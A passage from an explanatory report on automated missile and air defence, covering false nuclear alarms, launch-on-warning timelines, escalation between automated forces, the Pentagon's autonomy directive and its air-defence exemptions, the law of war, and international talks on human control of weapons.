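These cases are weak evidence about what a missile defence crew would do. The people involved had minutes to check, while a Red Sea captain with 9 to 15 seconds might have had to fire before noticing the first inconsistency. The alarms also came in peacetime, when people had reason to doubt an attack was coming. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) summarises political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the outcome could have been worse if the alarms had coincided with a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

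Scepticism about warnings is also dangerous. Brown worried that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who handled the faulty data so well could have recognised a real attack that came after it. An enemy able to insert false tracks could use them to make controllers dismiss a real attack.

### Launch on warning

Under a launch-on-warning policy, a country fires its missiles after its sensors indicate an attack but before the enemy's warheads land, to avoid losing the missiles on the ground. According to IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), American and Russian leaders both keep the option of retaliating before they have confirmed an attack.

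This policy sets a deadline that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Detection takes one minute, assessment six, reaching and briefing the leader five, and sending the order and launching eight. That leaves the leader ten minutes to decide. If a submarine fires from nearer the coast and its missile arrives in 15 minutes, the same steps take five minutes longer than the flight, even with no time for a decision. Officials can save time by shortening the assessment, but that is when they recognised the earlier alarms as false.

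Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, recounts one false alarm in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken at 3 a.m. with a report of 250 missiles, then of 2,200. He knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He was a minute from calling Carter when he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. The archive dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the time the June alarm began.

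A leader who trusts that retaliation will still be possible after an attack can wait. Missiles on submarines provide that assurance without automation. The Soviet Union also developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for use if a strike had killed its leaders. If contact with them was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles. Such a system reduces the pressure to act on a warning, but if its sensors were wrong, very few people could stop it.

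Missile defence can also give a leader more time to decide whether to retaliate. Suppose five missiles were on their way and the defence fired two interceptors at each. If each interceptor had an independent 80 percent chance of hitting, the defence would stop all five missiles about 82 percent of the time. The leader could therefore wait until after the interception attempt to decide, when it was clear whether the missiles had been real. Against 2,000 missiles, the same defence would make little difference.

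The rival may see the same shield as a threat. Suppose it has 300 missiles and fears a surprise attack that would destroy 270 of them. A shield with 60 interceptors could not stop all 300, but it might stop most of the remaining 30. The rival can respond by building more missiles or by planning to launch all 300 on warning. Planning to launch on warning is cheap and quick, but it makes a false alarm on the rival's side more dangerous for both countries. Stein and colleagues expect space-based interceptors to encourage destabilising responses of this general kind. Whether a defence calms a crisis therefore depends partly on its size compared with the force a rival expects to have left after a first strike.

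### When automated forces react to each other

False alarms usually begin inside one country's system, but two automated forces could also give each other real reasons for alarm. This could happen in a standoff between countries A and B if both let software control jamming and air defence.

| Time | Event | Rule that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A jams B's coastal radar to hide a surveillance drone | Protect the drone |
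| 5 s | B's software treats the jamming as the start of an attack and puts a missile battery in automatic mode | Prepare to fire when a radar loses its picture |
| 15 s | The battery fires at the drone | Destroy unidentified aircraft |
| 25 s | A second drone fires a missile at the battery's radar | Attack any radar that guides missiles |
| 70 s | The missile hits, and B's software orders a strike on A's airfield | Answer attacks on B's territory |

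Each rule looks defensive to the people who wrote it. B's first reaction also has some basis, since American doctrine treats a sudden rise in electronic warfare as a possible sign of attack. But the two countries come close to war over a drone within 70 seconds, less time than officials needed to dismiss the 1979 alarm.

If each of the four reactions has a 50 percent chance of following the previous event, about 6 percent of jamming incidents lead to the whole sequence. With 20 independent incidents a year, the chance of at least one full sequence is more than 70 percent. If the software is more predictable and each reaction has a 90 percent chance, the chance per incident rises to 66 percent. If a person must approve the last step, and is assumed to refuse nine mistaken strikes out of ten, it falls to about 7 percent. Waiting for approval at that point does little harm, because the airfield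 will still be there in an hour, but waiting for approval of the battery's first shot could mean that B loses the battery if the attack is real.

The attack assessment should also not rely on the defence's own reactions as evidence. If B's battery fires automatically at a false track, commanders elsewhere may take the firing as confirmation that an attack has begun, although the track and the firing both result from the same sensor's data. Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the job of judging whether the country was under attack from the job of responding.

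A small version of such a chain occurred on 3 June 1980, without any autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Following standard procedures, the Pacific Command responded to the conference by preparing its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that no attack was under way. Reporters later asked whether Soviet officers who saw American forces go on alert might start a "chain reaction". An unnamed defence official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

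Evidence about the effects of faster decision chains comes mainly from wargames. In 2020 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the results of a game in which the United States and its Asian allies faced China in a future confrontation. Both sides had autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game can reveal a possible route to war but not its likelihood, because the designers choose the scenario and how the machines behave.

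No publicly known war has started this way, and recent fighting suggests that governments treat interception and retaliation as separate decisions. In April 2024 Israel's defences dealt with Iran's missiles and drones in one night, but Israel waited several days before striking back. This record is reassuring about present arrangements, in which people still order the strikes, but it is weak evidence about forces that also automate the steps after interception.

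Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, argue that even a short human delay in such forces could leave later decisions out of date, and that overloaded officers might change the software's settings without permission. They also warn that small errors in tightly connected systems can quickly become large. The argument about delay is strongest for interception, where a late shot is useless. In retaliation, a delay can keep a small error from spreading.

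### Promises to keep people in control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, White House, 2024). China's official summary included the same point, Dawn reported.

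The sentence does not define human control, set a minimum time for a decision or provide a way to check compliance. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so software could still detect the attack, classify it as real and recommend the response. The wording would be satisfied even if a president had three minutes to accept that recommendation.

The United Nations reports that a General Assembly resolution adopted in December 2025 calls for human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments, and that every nuclear-armed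 state either abstained or voted against this one. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted no.

Neither text restricts automated conventional strikes such as the one on B's radar in the example. If that radar also watched for nuclear missiles, B's leaders would lose part of their warning system during a crisis and might read the loss as preparation for a nuclear attack. A person would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as both texts require, but with less evidence and less time.

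## Law and policy on automated defence

No treaty specifically requires a person to approve each shot in conventional air defence, and neither does American policy. American policy does require human judgement, but a commander can exercise it hours before a missile appears. The policy also makes automatic weapons easier to approve if they defend against sudden or massed attacks.

### The American standard

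The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force, but the directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary between weapons, situations and the functions of one weapon. Human judgement need not mean manual control; it can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A captain who sets the limits for a Phalanx gun and switches it to automatic could therefore meet the standard without approving individual shots.

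The directive's other requirements are more concrete. The display must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or request more input. Testers must try it against opponents who use realistic countermeasures, and errors caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys count as failures. Testers cannot fully meet the requirement for realistic countermeasures if, as DOT&E found, no American range can reproduce the jamming of an equally capable opponent.

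The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. It counts as operator-supervised if a person can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

A specific target group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. An operator who approves eight drones on a screen as targets is using the weapon semi-autonomously, whereas under a standing order to shoot down every Shahed, the software selects the targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a tank formation that scatters after a commander approves an attack on it, which makes it unclear whether a drone swarm may hunt the tanks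 one by one. The same doubt would arise if a wave of attacking drones split up on its way to three cities.

### Exemptions for air defence

Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The 2023 directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
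- operator-supervised weapons for local defence of crewed installations and platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks", if they engage materiel (equipment)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, also by engaging materiel
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example by jamming a radar

Exempt weapons still need testing, trained operators and a legal review, and the standard of human judgement still applies to them.

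Patriot's automatic mode rules out the first exemption, but the second probably covers it as long as the crew can stop a shot. The word "materiel" gives pilots little protection because in military usage it includes aircraft, so a crewed fighter probably qualifies as a target. The directive would therefore not have prevented an automatic battery from engaging an aircraft like the British Tornado.

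The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) included exemptions for defending crewed installations, and for defending crewed platforms with weapons on board. The 2023 version extended the exemptions to uncrewed vehicles and "networked defense", in which the weapon can be away from the place it protects. This suits systems such as IBCS, which connect distant radars and launchers.

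The 2012 version also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting new targets by itself if it lost its communications link. The 2023 policy section leaves this out. An interceptor drone that switched to a new target after losing its link would still fall outside the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, but the policy is now less explicit about lost links, which jamming causes.

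*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), from the Pentagon's news service, described the core of the policy as unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the changes were not radical, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Missile defence has attracted less objection than other uses of autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* lists it among the kinds of autonomous weapon that are broadly accepted and already used by dozens of militaries.

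In June 2026, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is only loosely true, because the directive expressly allows weapons that fire unless someone stops them.

Outsiders cannot check how officials apply the exemptions. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through senior review. Congress receives more information, including an annual report on autonomous weapons until 2029. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. The Pentagon must explain any waiver to the defence committees within 30 days under U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. But an exempt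 air defence weapon needs no waiver, so these notices do not cover it.

### The changes ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. By early December neither an updated version nor an official account of its changes appeared to be public. The Pentagon may have issued an update without publishing it, since the law requires it to notify congressional committees but not the public. The 2023 text is therefore the latest version outsiders can examine.

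The memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct it, but also for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It does not mention the exemptions for air defence. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops (Gallego, 2026). Gallego also warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger such an accident, because an ally could respond by restricting American use of its bases or airspace. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update at the Pentagon, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons.

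In April the Pentagon also approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets. The document is unpublished, but Amoussou (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on it in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. Under the new doctrine, AI is expected to start some steps under human supervision, whereas a person starts each action under the old procedures. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. Targeting doctrine mainly concerns attacks that a staff has time to prepare, so it probably matters more for strikes on missile launchers than for intercepting missiles in flight.

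Hegseth has since put pressure on officials who delay or deny requests to use defences against drones. A memo of 5 November requires them to record any such delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). In the earlier formula for when to fire, *L* is the loss from failing to stop a real threat and *F* is the harm from hitting a friend. The memo draws attention to *L*, so it encourages officials to approve more requests unless they record *F* with the same care.

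Congress may turn parts of the directive into law. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise and stop them, and to have a fail-safe return to manual control. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A central database would collect failures and near misses, which could preserve cases like USS Gettysburg's targeting of the third aircraft.

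The draft relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check these weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Like the directive, the draft does not define "appropriate" judgement or set a minimum time for a veto. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer, it was uncertain whether the Senate's provisions would pass. A separate U.S. Senate bill, *S. 4697* (2026), would also set design and safety requirements. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

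### The law of war and defensive fire

The law of war applies to defensive fire. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts its basic principles as binding custom. Three of these principles matter most for missile defence.

The principle of distinction allows forces to attack only combatants and military objectives. An incoming missile is plainly a military objective, but the difficulty is knowing whether a track is a missile. Before firing, a crew must do everything "feasible" to verify the target, and what is feasible depends on the time and equipment available. A crew with three minutes and a camera must do more to verify it than a crew with four seconds. The law doesn't specify how certain they must be as a percentage. But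 if only one alarm in five is real and the other four could be airliners, a commander would struggle to justify automatic fire at every alarm.

The principle of distinction protects civilians but not a force's own pilots, so mistakenly shooting down a friendly jet does not usually violate the law of war, though it may break safety rules or military law. The directive is broader, because its definition of an unintended engagement includes any person or object the commander did not mean to target.

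The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. In air defence, that harm often comes from falling wreckage. Protecting an ammunition depot from a drone may justify some risk to the houses beneath the interception. If the same drone is heading for an empty field, letting it land may be the lawful choice. Software that fires automatically needs a way to distinguish these cases.

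The principle of precaution requires commanders to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A crew that can abort an interceptor in flight can still cancel after launch, but only if someone is watching and the link to the interceptor works. Defenders also have duties towards civilians under their own control. Closing the airspace is an obvious precaution because it removes most of the aircraft that automatic fire could hit by mistake.

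Lawyers disagree about whether jamming is an "attack", since it causes no violence by itself. But false satellite-navigation signals meant for drones can also mislead an airliner.

### Who answers for a pre-authorised shot

Suppose that for ten minutes a commander lets a battery fire automatically at any track faster than 600 m/s. Interference from a friendly radar creates a false track at 850 m/s, the battery fires at it, and the missile hits an airliner. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS said responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software, but that does not settle which person is responsible.

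A commander's responsibility depends on what he or she could have foreseen. Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the Joint Chiefs, told CNN in a story carried by KTVZ that users need confidence that a system will stay within the law. A commander who knew that the battery produced false tracks and that an air route crossed its field of fire would have little basis for such confidence, while one who had tested the settings and had good reason to believe the airspace was empty would be in a much stronger position.

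Operators are responsible only for what they could have done. An operator who had 16 seconds and a clear sign that the target was an airliner might be at fault for not stopping the shot, but probably not if the system had labelled the target a missile and left only two seconds to act. The engineers who wrote the classification rules may have caused the error, but they are rarely criminally liable unless they knew of the danger.

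Even a serious mistake is usually not a war crime, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness. Command responsibility is hard to apply, because it holds commanders liable for crimes they should have prevented their subordinates from committing, and software cannot commit a crime. A court would have to judge the commander's own decision to switch the weapon on.

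A state is responsible for what its forces do even if no individual is guilty, so families can receive compensation without a conviction. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed on Iran Air flight 655, without admitting legal liability. The records the Senate committee wants would help investigators determine whether the settings, the operator or the sensor data caused a mistaken shot.

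### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. About 30 countries have called for a preventive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States does not support such a ban. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026.

On 21 November 2026 the members agreed to start developing rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

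The expert group's 2025 draft described autonomous weapons as systems that identify or select targets and engage them without human intervention in those tasks. A Phalanx in automatic mode would fit that description. The draft called for human judgement and control suited to the context, and for limits on targets, area and duration similar to those commanders already set for pre-authorised fire. It did not ban all autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft.

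In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It would restrict other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature and by requiring human supervision with time to intervene. An anti-missile gun could meet these conditions more easily on a warship far from civilian traffic than beside an airport. Wherever the gun is used, a four-second veto window might be too short to meet the supervision requirement.

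Human Rights Watch also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), it described automatic defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome as a step towards full autonomy, and questioned how much control a person has with only seconds to override the computer. Its proposals would not automatically ban defences that fire at missiles but, unlike the American directive, they would make how long a person has to override the computer a legal question.

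### China, Russia and Europe

China supports banning only a very narrow group of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their use, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon must have all five features to be banned. Almost any air defence system with a stop button would therefore fall outside the ban, however little time the operator had to press it.

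Russia has resisted binding rules and argues that existing law is sufficient. It has also objected to putting highly automated weapons already in service into a special category, a position that would leave its air defences unaffected.

European governments place more emphasis on human control, though not on approval of every shot. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British policy as requiring "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO's principles as requiring clear human responsibility. In 2022, France, Germany and several other European states proposed outlawing weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulating other autonomous weapons. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

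Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

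Neither account would clearly change how a missile battery operates. Both countries rely on automatic modes against fast missiles. They would have to give up those modes if "involved" means approving each shot, but could keep them all if a commander's advance permission is enough.

### When a defensive system can also attack

The American exemptions depend on how a weapon is meant to be used, and many weapons have more than one use. The US Navy's Standard Missile 6 can hit ships as well as aircraft and missiles, and Russia has fired S-300 air defence missiles at ground targets in Ukraine. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval, so the same launcher can need senior review for one task but not another.

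The table applies the 2023 text to some invented cases. The answers are inferences, since the Pentagon does not publish its own.

| Automatic use | Exempt from senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at an incoming missile, with an operator able to stop it | Yes | Supervised local defence |
| A supervised battery 50 km away protects an air base | Yes, since 2023 | Networked defence |
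| The ship's gun fires at boats that have not attacked | Probably not | No attack to intercept |
| Supervised interceptors destroy drones taking off deep in enemy territory | Doubtful | Hard to call "local" |
| A battery fires at the launcher of an incoming missile | Probably not | A counterstrike, not an interception |
| An orbital interceptor fires with no possible veto | No | Unsupervised, and it shields a whole country |
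| A jammer blinds enemy radars ahead of a bombing raid | Yes | The non-kinetic exemption covers attack too |

A weapon is most clearly defensive when an attack has already begun, it fires only at what is attacking, and it protects a limited place. The distinction is less clear when a defender moves forward. A destroyer that sails close to an enemy coast is still defending its crew when it shoots down the aircraft sent to drive it away, even if its presence is part of an offensive.

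Software makes it easier to remove human control from a weapon or to expand what it can target. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission unaided, but operators reportedly still decide whether each one attacks. An order or a software update could remove that decision. An update could also enable an interceptor drone that recognises Shaheds by camera to recognise trucks. That update would require a new review, but someone watching the drone take off could not tell which version it carried.

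CSIS wants the directive to cover command software as well as the weapons it directs, in both attack and defence. Reviewers would then examine the program that assigns a hundred interceptors as well as each interceptor. This would help with networks in which no single weapon selects its own target. It could also subject routine air defence software to slow reviews by senior officials, unless the existing exemptions applied to it too.

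The exemption for jamming is the hardest to justify as a rule about defence, because it applies even when nobody is under attack. Jamming kills nobody directly, which is a reason to let software act quickly. But in the earlier example of two automated forces, one country's jamming of a coastal radar was the first step towards a strike on an airfield, and the directive would have let software jam that radar without senior review.
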